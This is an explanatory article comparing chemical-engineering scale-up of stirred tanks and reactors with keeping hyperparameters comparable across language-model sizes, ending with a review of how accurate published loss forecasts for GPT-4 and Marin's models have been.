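In tests without a reaction, changing the liquid can sometimes help engineers match both the Reynolds and Froude numbers. A model a tenth as long would need a liquid whose ratio of viscosity to density is about a thirty-second of the original's. If the full-size vessel holds water, no ordinary liquid has a ratio that low. In a reactor, the engineer usually can't change the liquid without changing the chemistry.

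Engineers therefore choose which dimensionless numbers to match. *Scale effects methodology applied to uprising jets in ASTRID* (2026) describes a scale model of the vessel of ASTRID, a French design for a sodium-cooled nuclear reactor. The researchers could not match every number between the model and the reactor, so they used the flow equations to find the most relevant ones. In the zone where hot jets rise towards the structure above the core, these were the Reynolds number and the Euler number, which compares pressure with inertia.

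### A stirred tank made ten times larger

A cylindrical tank 30 centimetres wide is filled with water to a depth of 30 centimetres, or about 21 litres. A six-blade stirrer 10 centimetres across turns five times a second. The Reynolds number is 1,000 × 5 × 0.1² / 0.001, or 50,000. Cleaver, in *Rules of Thumb*, a guide for practising engineers, says fully turbulent mixing starts at a Reynolds number of around 10,000.

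In turbulent flow, this type of stirrer has a constant power number of about 5, so the power is 5 × 1,000 × 5³ × 0.1⁵, or 6.25 watts. The number of revolutions needed to mix the tank is also constant. Cleaver calculates 39 revolutions for a tank of these proportions, using the rule of thumb that the contents must pass through the stirrer five times. At five revolutions per second, mixing takes 7.8 seconds.

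If every length becomes ten times larger, the volume rises by a factor of 1,000, to 21 cubic metres. Engineers most often keep the power per unit of volume constant. Power is proportional to n³d⁵, where n is the stirring speed, and volume is proportional to d³, so power per volume is proportional to n³d². Since d² rises by a factor of 100, n³ must fall by a factor of 100, and n falls by a factor of 4.6, the cube root of 100.

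The other changes follow from this. Mixing still takes 39 revolutions, so it takes 4.6 times as long. The blade tip speed, πnd, rises by a factor of 10/4.6, or 2.2. The Reynolds number, which is proportional to nd², rises by a factor of 100/4.6, or about 21. The side wall, which is cooled by a water jacket, has 100 times the area but 1,000 times the volume to cool, so the area per unit of volume falls to a tenth.

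The table compares this choice with three others for the same large tank.

| | Small tank | Large: same power per volume | Large: same mixing time | Large: same tip speed | Large: same Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutions per minute | 300 | 65 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| Mixing time | 7.8 s | 36 s | 7.8 s | 78 s | 13 min |
| Tip speed (m/s) | 1.6 | 3.4 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Total power | 6.25 W | 6.25 kW | 625 kW | 625 W | 0.6 W |
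| Power per litre (W) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| Reynolds number | 50,000 | 1.1 million | 5 million | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Jacket area per volume (m²/m³) | 13 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Keeping the Reynolds number the same would mean stirring 21 tonnes of water with about half a watt, at three revolutions per minute. Heavy solids would sink, and a reaction that took a few minutes would finish before the tank was mixed. Keeping the mixing time the same would need 100 times as much power per litre. The University of Manchester's *Stirred-Tank Reactors* gives the same figure. The blade tips would move at 16 metres per second, which could damage living cells or fragile crystals.

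*Process development for antifungal production by Bacillus subtilis BS20* compared three of these choices: equal Reynolds number, equal power per volume and equal tip speed. The researchers moved a bacterial fermentation from a 1-litre vessel to a 10-litre one and measured how strongly the product stopped a fungus from growing. The product was weaker with an equal Reynolds number than with either of the other two choices, and weaker than in the original vessel. The researchers attribute this to poor mixing at the low stirring speed.

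*Mixer Scale-Up Demands Constant Attention* (2013), an article in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, goes further and advises that keeping a dimensionless number constant often gives wrong or impractical results. Keeping tip speed or power per volume constant works more often, though both have units. This is consistent with dimensional analysis, which guarantees the same behaviour at both scales only when all the relevant dimensionless numbers match.

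None of the four choices helps with cooling, because the jacket area per litre depends only on size and shape. T2 had the same problem when it went from a one-litre flask to a production reactor. Cleaver suggests giving up geometric similarity in such cases and adding cooling surface. Coils inside the tank would provide that surface, but they also obstruct the flow, so the small tank needs matching coils to remain a good model of the mixing.

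### Finding what limits the process

Johnstone and Thring use the regime concept to choose which similarities to preserve. A process may involve mixing, heat transfer, diffusion and reaction, but often one of them limits the result. The engineer should identify that one and keep it similar, and can let the others vary as long as they don't become limiting. If the reaction limits the output, the large vessel needs the same temperature, concentrations and reaction time as the small one, and only enough stirring to keep mixing from becoming the limit. If the rate at which a gas dissolves limits the output, the engineer has to preserve the conditions that set the size and number of the bubbles.

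A pilot plant can mislead when a different mechanism limits the full-size plant, as could happen with the two tanks above. By Cleaver's rule of thumb, mixing doesn't interfere with a reaction whose half-life (the time it takes to use up half the reactant) is at least eight times the mixing time. At the same power per litre, a half-life of two minutes is 15 times the mixing time in the small tank but only 3.3 times in the large one. Results from the small tank therefore reflect only the chemistry, while the large tank's output also depends on mixing, and repeating the small trial would not reveal this.

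The engineer could reveal it by stirring the small tank more slowly. At 65 revolutions per minute, the small tank takes 36 seconds to mix, the same as the large one, and its flow is still just turbulent, with a Reynolds number of about 10,800. Cleaver recommends making small equipment perform worse in this way so that it behaves like the large equipment. However, this matches only one property at a time. The slowed tank has a hundredth of the large tank's power per litre, so it would be a poor guide to bubble or droplet size, which needs a separate trial.

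Identifying the regime takes experiments. *Scale-Up Considerations in Cosmetic Manufacture*, an article in a cosmetic chemists' journal, recommends running the pilot at three stirring speeds and plotting the result against speed. A flat line means mixing isn't the limit at those speeds, and a slope suggests it is. The article also warns about small high-speed laboratory mixers, which can deliver half a horsepower per gallon, or about 100 watts per litre. A product that comes out well at that intensity may not need so much power, so the chemist has to turn the mixer down until the product gets worse. Changing the temperature is another test, because warming a liquid by 10 degrees roughly doubles the rate of many reactions but speeds up diffusion much less.

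The summary of a 2013 AIChE conference talk, *Pilot Plant Controlling Regimes and Scale-up Similitude*, states that engineers seldom determine which regime controls a pilot plant and may therefore preserve the wrong kind of similarity. The summary gives no figures, so this is one practitioner's judgement. *Insights into Flow and Continuous Systems in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, a review of drug manufacturing, likewise advises running experiments to find out which aspects of mixing affect the product before deciding what to hold constant.

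In some processes, no single mechanism limits the overall rate. If mixing and reaction take about equally long and only one is kept similar, the other will still change with size. Johnstone and Thring regard such mixed regimes as much harder to scale up, and it can be worth changing the conditions so that one mechanism clearly dominates.

### Extrapolating within a regime

When the dimensionless numbers can't be matched, Johnstone and Thring turn to extrapolation. The engineer varies conditions in the pilot plant, fits a power law that relates one dimensionless number to another, and extends it to the values expected in the full-size plant. This requires knowing the shape of the curve beyond the range of the pilot data, which isn't necessary under full similarity because both plants are then at the same point on the curve.

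Heat transfer to the jacket is a typical example. The Nusselt number, hL/λ, is the ratio of the heat that reaches the wall of a stirred tank to the heat that would reach it by conduction alone. The coefficient h is the heat transferred per square metre for each degree of temperature difference, and λ is the liquid's thermal conductivity. In turbulent flow, the Nusselt number rises roughly as the Reynolds number to the power 2/3. At the same power per litre, the large tank's Reynolds number is 21.5 times higher, so its Nusselt number is 7.7 times higher. Because L is ten times larger, h falls by 23%, and the large tank also has only a tenth of the wall area per litre.

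The pilot might cover stirring speeds from 100 to 600 revolutions per minute, or Reynolds numbers from 17,000 to 100,000. The large tank runs at a Reynolds number of 1.1 million. If the engineer fitted an exponent of 0.60 instead of 0.67, the difference would be small over the pilot's range, but the forecast of h for the large tank would be about 18% too low.

A change of regime causes much larger errors. Below a Reynolds number of about 10, where flow is smooth, the power number is inversely proportional to the Reynolds number, but above 10,000 the power number is constant. An engineer who tested only thick syrups would find that a power law fits the data very well. Extending it to the small tank of water would underestimate the power by a factor of several thousand, and the syrup data would contain no sign of this error. Scaling laws for loss are also extrapolated in this way, though this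 is an analogy, and language models have no established counterpart to the Reynolds number.

Fitted relationships can also change with scale within a single regime. *Development of a multiscale model for the design and scale-up of gas/liquid stirred tanks* estimated that, under a conventional scale-up rule, the rate at which gas dissolves per unit of volume falls by at least 20% as the tank gets larger. Conditions vary across a large tank, and a single average value does not capture this variation.

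### What simulation has changed

Process simulators calculate the flows of material and energy through a whole plant, so an engineer can test how a change in one unit affects the others before building them. For a single vessel, the simpler models divide the contents into connected zones, some perfectly mixed and others where liquid leaves in the order it entered. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the vessel into small cells and solves the equations for mass, momentum and energy in each. It can show where a tank will mix poorly or overheat, even if no two sizes of the tank are similar.

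These calculations have become much larger and faster. *Modeling of industrial multiphase reactors* (Chew, Syamlal and colleagues, 2026) reviews simulations of vessels that contain mixtures such as gas bubbles in liquid or solid particles in gas. Industrial simulations now use one to ten billion cells, and graphics processors have made some of them about 100 times faster. Neural networks trained on the results of detailed simulations can be 1,000 times faster than conventional CFD.

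The equations for such mixtures are incomplete in practice. Even a simulation with billions of cells is too coarse to follow every bubble in an industrial reactor, so it needs extra formulas, called closures, for what happens inside a cell, such as how strongly the liquid drags on a bubble or when bubbles merge and break up. Chew and colleagues report that these formulas are still empirical and specific to particular regimes. Common formulas for breaking and merging give markedly different bubble sizes under identical conditions. A full high-fidelity simulation of such an industrial reactor is still out of reach, and Chew and colleagues expect reliable predictions at that scale to take another decade or more.

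Simulation has therefore moved part of the scale-up problem into the closures. *Experimentally validated numerical modelling of reacting multiphase flows in stirred tank reactors*, a Finnish thesis, says that the standard design formulas for stirred tanks come mostly from laboratory and pilot vessels, so they are unreliable for larger ones. A simulation has the same weakness when its closures come from small equipment. Neural networks don't remove this weakness. Chew and colleagues warn that fast substitutes for a full simulation "can fail catastrophically under extrapolation", and that faster tools make it easier to get wrong answers that look plausible. They recommend building conservation laws into the networks and checking the results against measurements.

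Engineers disagree about how far simulation can replace pilot plants. In PEARL's *Preface* (2021), Chaouki and Sotudeh-Gharebagh argue that companies have shrunk their pilot plants to save money, leaving a gap in knowledge between the pilot and the full-size plant that simulation should help to fill. They propose drafting the industrial design directly from laboratory results, then using simulations, laboratory tests or a small pilot to resolve the greatest uncertainties. A pilot built this way can be cheaper because it is needed to test only a few things, but the engineer has to know which things to test.

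## Keeping the training recipe comparable across model sizes

The scaling ladder serves the same purpose for an AI developer as a pilot plant does for a chemical engineer. A forecast from it relies on the small models differing from the target model only in size and amount of data. Giving every model the same settings doesn't make them comparable in this way, because a learning rate that suits a small model can be many times too high for a large one. The fitted curve then mixes the effect of size with the effect of bad settings.

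Suppose the true reducible loss halves each time compute rises 100-fold, from 1.0 for a small model to 0.5 for a medium one and 0.25 for the target. If poor settings add 0.1 to the small model's loss, the measured loss falls from 1.1 to 0.5, and extending that trend gives a forecast of 0.23, which is too optimistic. If they add 0.1 to the medium model's loss instead, the forecast is 0.36, which is much too pessimistic.

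Developers can avoid this by tuning each model on the ladder separately, so that every point reflects the best performance at that size. The target run usually happens only once, so its settings have to come from smaller models through rules known as hyperparameter transfer.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A network's width, n, is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Each output y of a layer is a weighted sum of its n inputs:

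y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random, so the products have random signs and mostly cancel. If the inputs are about 1 in size, the sum y is about √n times the size of a typical weight. Developers therefore start with weights of about 1/√n in size, which keeps y about 1 in size at any width.

Training upsets this balance. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, regardless of the size of the calculated adjustment. These moves all push y in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling, and y changes by about ηn. With η = 0.001, one step changes y by 0.13 at a width of 128 and by 8.2 at a width of 8,192, which is enough to overwhelm the layer's previous output.

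The blog post *Why Your Learning Rate Doesn't Transfer* demonstrates the effect on a three-layer network. At the start of training, the typical output is between 0.15 and 0.6 at every width. After four steps of Adam with the same learning rate, it is 0.87 at a width of 128, 7.4 at 2,048 and 342 at 8,192.

Making η proportional to 1/n fixes the problem in the hidden layers. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a full set of such rules, called maximal update parametrization (μP). Standard settings make a network's internal values grow without bound as it gets wider, and another well-known scheme keeps it from learning internal features. μP is the only scheme that avoids both problems. The table applies its rules to a model 16 times as wide as the one the developer tuned.

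| | Typical starting weight | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | 4 times smaller | 16 times lower | 16 times higher |
| Output layer | 16 times smaller | 16 times lower | 16 times higher |

The embeddings need no correction because each token looks up its own row, which involves no sum across the width. The output layer starts with extra-small weights because training shifts its inputs in directions that match those weights. With starting weights of 1/√n, the resulting changes in the layer's output would grow as √n. In the usual version of Adam, weight decay shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to η times the decay setting, so the setting has to rise as η falls to keep the shrinkage the same.

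Yang and colleagues tested the rules by tuning a 40-million-parameter model and using its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The rules don't guarantee that settings transfer to a different batch size or length of training.

Transfer across width is also only approximate. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) explains that it becomes exact only for infinitely wide networks, and that searching a coarse grid of settings adds more error. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) lists assumptions of the theory that fail in practice. The theory assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps, but in real runs it is smaller. It also assumes that the dataset has a fixed size and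 that the changes to the weights line up fully with the layer's inputs, as in the estimate of ηn above. In real networks this alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete.

### Depth, batch size and training length

*u-μP* (2024) tested a variant of these rules and found that the best learning rate stayed constant across widths, changed slightly with batch size and the number of steps, and changed more with depth. It recommends making the small models narrower than the target rather than shallower.

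Depth matters because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. With L layers, the sum of these contributions grows as √L if they are unrelated and as L if they all agree. CompleteP, a 2025 extension of μP by Nolan Dey and colleagues, divides each contribution by Lᵅ, where α is between ½ and 1. Dey and colleagues found that hyperparameter transfer got worse at α = ½. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues found in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025) that both ½ and 1 worked in their version, Complete(d)P. They also corrected CompleteP's rule for a tiny constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. The error was small, but until they fixed it, the network failed their tests for consistent behavior across sizes.

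Complete(d)P adds rules for batch size and training length. When batches are small, the adjustment Adam calculates is mostly noise, and Adam divides it by the size of that noise. A batch four times as large halves the noise, so the useful part of each step doubles. The run also has a quarter as many steps, so each must make four times the progress. Doubling the learning rate provides the remaining factor of two, so the learning rate should rise as the square root of the batch size.

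Longer training calls for a lower learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best rate was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, an exponent of 0.5. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2025) had fitted exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues could also keep the learning rate fixed by enlarging the batch in proportion to the data, which leaves the number of steps unchanged. They expect this to fail once batches get large enough.

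How the learning rate should fall during a run also depends on the run's length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues then tested how well a large set of settings transfers. They tuned a model with 50 million parameters, giving 13 kinds of component their own settings. With the best single set of settings for the whole model, training took 2.3 times as long to reach the same loss. They then used both sets to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using about 420 times the compute. At that size, training with the shared settings took only about 1.3 times as long as with the detailed ones. They don't know whether the gain shrank because the transfer was imperfect or because large models benefit less. Either way, a developer who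 measured the gain only on the small model would have overestimated it for the large one.

### The Delphi rule

The alternative to deriving transfer rules is to find the best settings at several sizes and fit a curve to them, as forecasters do with the loss. Delphi, a series of models from the open project Marin, combines the two approaches. It starts from reference values of 64 sequences per batch, 2.5 billion training tokens and a learning rate of 0.0063. With Complete(d)P's square-root rule for batch size, the learning rate for B sequences per batch and T tokens is

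η = 0.0063 × √(B/64) × (2.5 billion/T)^0.3

One Delphi model has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 7.0 billion tokens in 53,131 steps, or 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step. The batch correction is √(32/64), or 0.71, and the length correction is (2.5/7.0)^0.3, or 0.74. The learning rate is therefore about 0.0033.

The largest Delphi model trained on 600 billion tokens, 240 times the reference amount. At an unchanged batch size, the rule lowers the learning rate by a factor of 5.2. Complete(d)P's exponent of 0.5 would lower it by a factor of 15.5, so the choice of exponent within Bjorck and colleagues' range changes the learning rate about threefold.

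Delphi's optimizer, Adam with Hyperball, is meant to make most other corrections unnecessary. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hyperball, which treats a layer's weights as a single arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. At each step, the optimizer moves the arrow's tip by the learning rate, η, times the arrow's length, then rescales the arrow to its original length. A learning rate of 0.0063 turns the arrow by at most about a third of a degree per step, whatever the size of the layer.

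Only the arrow's direction matters much, because the normalisation layers largely cancel changes in its length. But a longer arrow turns less for a step of the same size. Wen and colleagues argue that weight decay helps ordinary training mainly by controlling the length, and so the rate of turning. Hyperball fixes the length, and Delphi's recipe uses no weight decay for these layers.

Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across models of 4 to 512 layers with Hyperball, compared with 3 to 4 without it. With Hyperball, it also varied by a factor of 1.4 across a 16-fold range of widths. The learning rates they tested were spaced about that far apart, so the true variation could be smaller or somewhat larger.

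Why some drift might remain follows from the sum above. Under Hyperball, a typical weight moves by about η/√n. If all the moves line up, y changes by η√n, and η should fall by a factor of four when the width rises 16-fold. If they are unrelated, y changes by η and no correction is needed. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives a law that falls between these cases. For a later series of mixture-of-experts models, Marin fitted a learning rate proportional to

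√(tokens per batch) / (tokens^0.346 × width^0.345)

This rate falls by a factor of 2.6 over a 16-fold range of widths. The power for training length is close to Delphi's 0.3. Dial's models differ from Wen and colleagues' in design and optimizer, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they show that training with Hyperball still requires checking for drift.

*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) disputes the source of Hyperball's other advantage, faster training. It reproduces the behaviour of a Hyperball optimizer with Muon, an ordinary optimizer, by changing only the learning-rate schedule so that the weights change direction faster early in training. That would mean part of the speed-up comes from tuning, but it doesn't affect the evidence on transfer.

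Marin's forecast for the largest Delphi model was within 0.2% of the final loss. This suggests that the settings stayed comparable across model sizes, but not that they were the best ones, since settings that were equally poor at every size would also give a smooth curve.

### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues tested the other approach, tuning every size separately. They trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. They fitted the scaling law to models of up to 34 million parameters, checked it at 67 and 134 million, and kept the 268-million size for a final test. With 4 combinations of settings per size, they could see no law. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

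Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also mattered, reducing the squared error on the test models by 98%. A rough law was still visible without this step, but none was visible with too little tuning.

Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. Among random combinations, 7.9% had a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one such combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

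This is still a loose standard. At four or five characters per token, a difference of 0.1 bits per character changes the loss by about 0.3 per token, nearly twice the reducible loss that the refitted Chinchilla law predicts for a 70-billion-parameter model. A run can count as near-optimal and still be far too inaccurate for a forecast, which helps explain why a good fit took 256 combinations.

Lourie and colleagues describe the difficulty of tuning by an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, the number of independent directions in which changing the settings near the optimum affects the loss. With M random tries, the expected gap to the best loss shrinks as M to the power −2/γ. Trying four times as many combinations therefore halves the gap if γ is 4 and makes it 16 times smaller if γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

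They conclude that developers should do most of their tuning on the smallest models, where each run takes the least compute. The largest models may then need only a little adjustment. If data grows in proportion to parameters, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues tried to model how the effect of the settings changes with size, but did not consistently improve on the assumption that it doesn't change.

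That result covers models up to 268 million parameters. For a model the size of Chinchilla, a slightly wrong learning rate could waste a lot of money while barely raising the loss, because even a small reduction in loss takes so much compute.

Lourie and colleagues used small models to compare two transformer designs, post-norm and pre-norm. The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. The team trained 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs at one billion parameters. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest.

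Models with equal loss had similar accuracy on a few easy tasks, whichever design they used, so loss was a fair basis for choosing between designs. Pre-norm became much easier to tune as models grew, while post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs still clustered around a worse loss.

The extrapolated curves were inconclusive, so these checks helped decide the choice in favour of pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues already knew that the field had settled on pre-norm, so the experiment is weaker evidence than a correct choice between designs still in dispute would be.

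### How far the comparison with similarity goes

Some researchers compare these rules with physics. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) discusses the Reynolds number alongside the settings of a training run. In some kinds of training, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps leaves the course of training nearly unchanged, so the combination matters more than each quantity separately, as with the Reynolds number. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) applies the renormalization group, which physicists use to relate systems with different numbers of parts, to adjusting settings when the amount of training data changes.

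*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports the closest counterpart to two similar vessels. The loss curves of models of different sizes fall on a single curve after a simple rescaling, but only when developers scale the training settings by a particular recipe. As with vessels, the match depends on holding the right quantities fixed.

Several ratios could serve as dimensionless numbers for training runs. One is tokens per parameter, and another is the batch size divided by the critical batch size, the size around which larger batches stop reducing the number of steps proportionally. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) studies a third, B/(ηλD), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and B and D are the batch and dataset sizes in tokens. Roughly, 1/(ηλ) is the number of recent steps that still influence the weights, and D/B is the number of steps in the run. The ratio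 is therefore the fraction of the run that still influences the weights. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps, or a tenth of a run of 100,000.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the best value of this ratio follows a power law in tokens per parameter, whereas earlier work had suggested keeping the ratio constant. One dimensionless number is therefore a function of another, as with the stirred tank.

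The parallel doesn't extend to the Buckingham pi theorem, which uses the units of physical quantities to determine how many dimensionless numbers engineers need. Parameters, tokens, layers and learning rates have no units, so a developer can't use the theorem to find how many ratios matter. *AI Buckingham* (2026) notes that even for physical quantities, a given list allows infinitely many equally valid sets of dimensionless numbers, and the theorem doesn't identify the most useful one.

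In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, Filatov, Wang and colleagues looked for a quantity that stays the same in all well-tuned runs. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the best combination of learning rate and batch size always gave the output layer's weights the same size, measured by a particular norm. Some worse combinations also gave that size, so matching it is necessary but not sufficient for the best result. They write that no unifying principle yet explains why settings transfer.

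Developers have more freedom than chemical engineers because they can set a different learning rate for every layer, but their requirements sometimes still conflict. For example, if tokens per parameter and the number of steps both stay constant, a model 100 times larger needs batches 100 times larger, which may exceed the critical batch size. The developer then has to choose which of the two to keep constant.

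A change in batch size can also reverse a comparison, as a change of regime can in a reactor. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), the optimizer KL-SOAP gave the lowest loss with the smallest batches, but Shampoo gave the lowest loss when batches were about 16 times larger. A team that chose its optimizer from a ladder of small-batch runs would have picked the wrong one for a target run with large batches.

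As with the slowed stirrer, a developer can sometimes expose such a problem by making conditions in the small trial worse. Dial reports that Marin first applied Hyperball to the embeddings as well, and a small model trained without obvious trouble. The largest spike in the embeddings' calculated adjustments was about 6 times the median. Multiplying the embeddings' learning rate by only 1.2 raised the largest spike to 60 times the median, and multiplying it by 1.4 raised the spike to 700 times. Marin took the embeddings out of Hyperball before starting the large run.

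## How accurate published loss forecasts have been

Developers who fit a curve to finished runs already know the largest run's result, so they can change the formula or leave out runs that don't fit until the curve passes close to it. A preregistered forecast, which a developer publishes before the target run starts, prevents this. Few such forecasts exist for large language models, and the clearest recent ones come from one project, Marin.

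### GPT-4 and a set of 104 models

OpenAI described the best-known early forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's early results, and reported that it was highly accurate.

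OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of 10,000, far more than the later public forecasts did. But OpenAI disclosed the forecast only after GPT-4 was finished, and it plotted the result on a chart without stating the predicted loss, the measured loss or the fitted constants. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the error or repeat the test, and they have to trust that OpenAI would also have reported a failed forecast.

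Samir Gadre and colleagues gave much more detail a year later. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used low-compute runs to predict the losses of two high-compute ones, each with an extrapolation factor of about 300. One had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, or about 640 per parameter. Developers often overtrain small models like this because they are cheaper to run after training. Both forecasts came close to the measured losses.

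This test was retrospective, because the team already had all the results when it published. It is still useful evidence that loss remains predictable far from the ratio that makes the best use of training compute.

### Marin's forecasts for Delphi, a 129B model and Snowball

Marin published its Delphi results in May 2026. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models, reports a preregistered loss forecast for the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. That run took about 10²³ operations, roughly 300 times the compute used for the forecast. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction.

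By Hoffmann's constants, 300 times more compute would lower the loss at this scale from about 2.42 to 2.00. An error of 0.2% is 0.004, or about 1% of the fall that Marin had to predict. This estimate is rough because Marin used different data and split text into tokens differently, so Delphi's own constants would be somewhat different.

One close result could be luck. The Delphi collection also contains held-out models at 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and Marin repeated held-out runs with different random seeds, so other researchers can check the method on more than one run. Some of them may get worse forecasts. On four ladders, including Delphi, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits, extended about as far as Marin's, gave estimates of the compute needed that differed by a factor of at least 14. Marin's success is therefore evidence for its whole procedure, including the choice of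 formula and of runs to fit, and someone who fitted the same data differently could have made a much less accurate forecast.

Marin's next large run trained a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as the largest Delphi model. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a preregistered forecast of 2.252, and according to a summary published with the post, the final loss was lower. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that it was within 1% of the forecast, which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.25.

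A loss lower than forecast is still a forecasting error, even though it benefits the developer. A team that underestimates how well a training recipe will perform may choose a worse one or buy more compute than it needs.

Snowball is a mixture of experts with 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active. It trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 5,000 per active parameter. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) calls it heavily overtrained and explains that Marin designed it partly for fast inference. Dial reports that Snowball's loss was within 1% of the target and that neither it nor the 129-billion-parameter model had any loss spikes. A loss target isn't necessarily a preregistered forecast, so Snowball is weaker evidence than the other two runs.

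Dial also warns against comparing Snowball's training loss with the 129-billion-parameter model's. Snowball's training data contained more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so its loss would have been lower even if the model were no better. A loss target is therefore meaningful only for a stated mix of text, and Marin changed Snowball's mix during the run.

### What a small error in loss means

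An error of 1% sounds small, but it can be a large share of a big model's reducible loss. By Hoffmann's constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.921, of which only 0.227 is reducible. Suppose the finished model turns out 1% worse than forecast. The extra loss is 0.019, which is 8.4% of the reducible loss. Since the reducible loss falls as compute to the power 0.155, the developer can calculate how much smaller a run would have been enough for this result:

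1.084^(1/0.155) ≈ 1.7

The run did only as well as the developer had expected from a run with 1.7 times less compute, so about 41% of its compute brought no benefit. A forecast error of 0.2% corresponds to about 10% of the compute.

The table repeats the calculation for a much smaller and a larger model. The last two columns give the share of compute effectively lost.

| Target run | Reducible loss | Loss 0.2% above forecast | Loss 1% above forecast |
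|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, 8 billion tokens | 1.111 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.227 | 10% | 41% |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 0.113 | 18% | 62% |

The same percentage error matters more as models grow, because less reducible loss remains. How much it matters also depends on the estimate of irreducible loss, which is poor when it comes from small runs. With the constants from the 2024 refit of Hoffmann's data, the figures for the 70-billion-parameter model rise from 10% to 13% and from 41% to about 50%.

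Hall writes that Marin now knows almost exactly what model it will get before a run starts. That is fair for the Delphi result, where the same calculation puts the error at roughly 8% of compute. A forecast with an error of up to 1% in loss is less precise. It can still show that a run is going badly wrong, but a developer using it to choose between two recipes could easily pick the worse one if the better recipe would save only a fifth of the compute.

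### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin's largest model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. It has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and it trained on 18 trillion tokens. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, put the planned compute at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 27 times the compute of the largest Delphi model.

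Marin registered its forecast in the run's public GitHub tracker. Marin used runs about 300 times smaller to predict the model's loss on Paloma, a benchmark of text from many sources. The fit used only four ladder models. The usual kind of curve has three constants, so four points give very little evidence about whether its shape is right.

*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026), an outside study, tested the forecast while the run was under way. It compared a copy of Marin's scaling law saved on 25 August with the 14 later checkpoints in the public log on 24 September, which covered the run up to 14.6% of its length. The law was off by 0.058 on average, or about 2% to 3% of a loss between 2 and 3. That error is larger than any Marin has reported for its earlier forecasts.

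The comparison isn't quite fair to Marin because its earlier figures are for the end of a run. Early in a run, the loss depends heavily on the learning rate, which Marin lowered steadily until the end, so a gap 15% of the way through training may narrow or grow by the end. Hall wrote in early September that the run was lining up with the predictions. Li and Liu's result doesn't contradict this if the aim was to notice a failing run, but it suggests that the law's predictions were off by more than 1% early in training.

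Li and Liu had also made their own forecast with TabPFN, a neural network trained to fill in missing values in tables of numbers. They used it to predict the large run's losses from a table of past measurements from the ladder. With the ladder alone, its average error was 0.079, worse than that of Marin's law. When they added five early measurements from the large run, the error fell to 0.022. All 14 later measurements fell inside TabPFN's 90% prediction range. This is weak evidence that the range was right, because neighbouring points on one loss curve tend to be high or low together.

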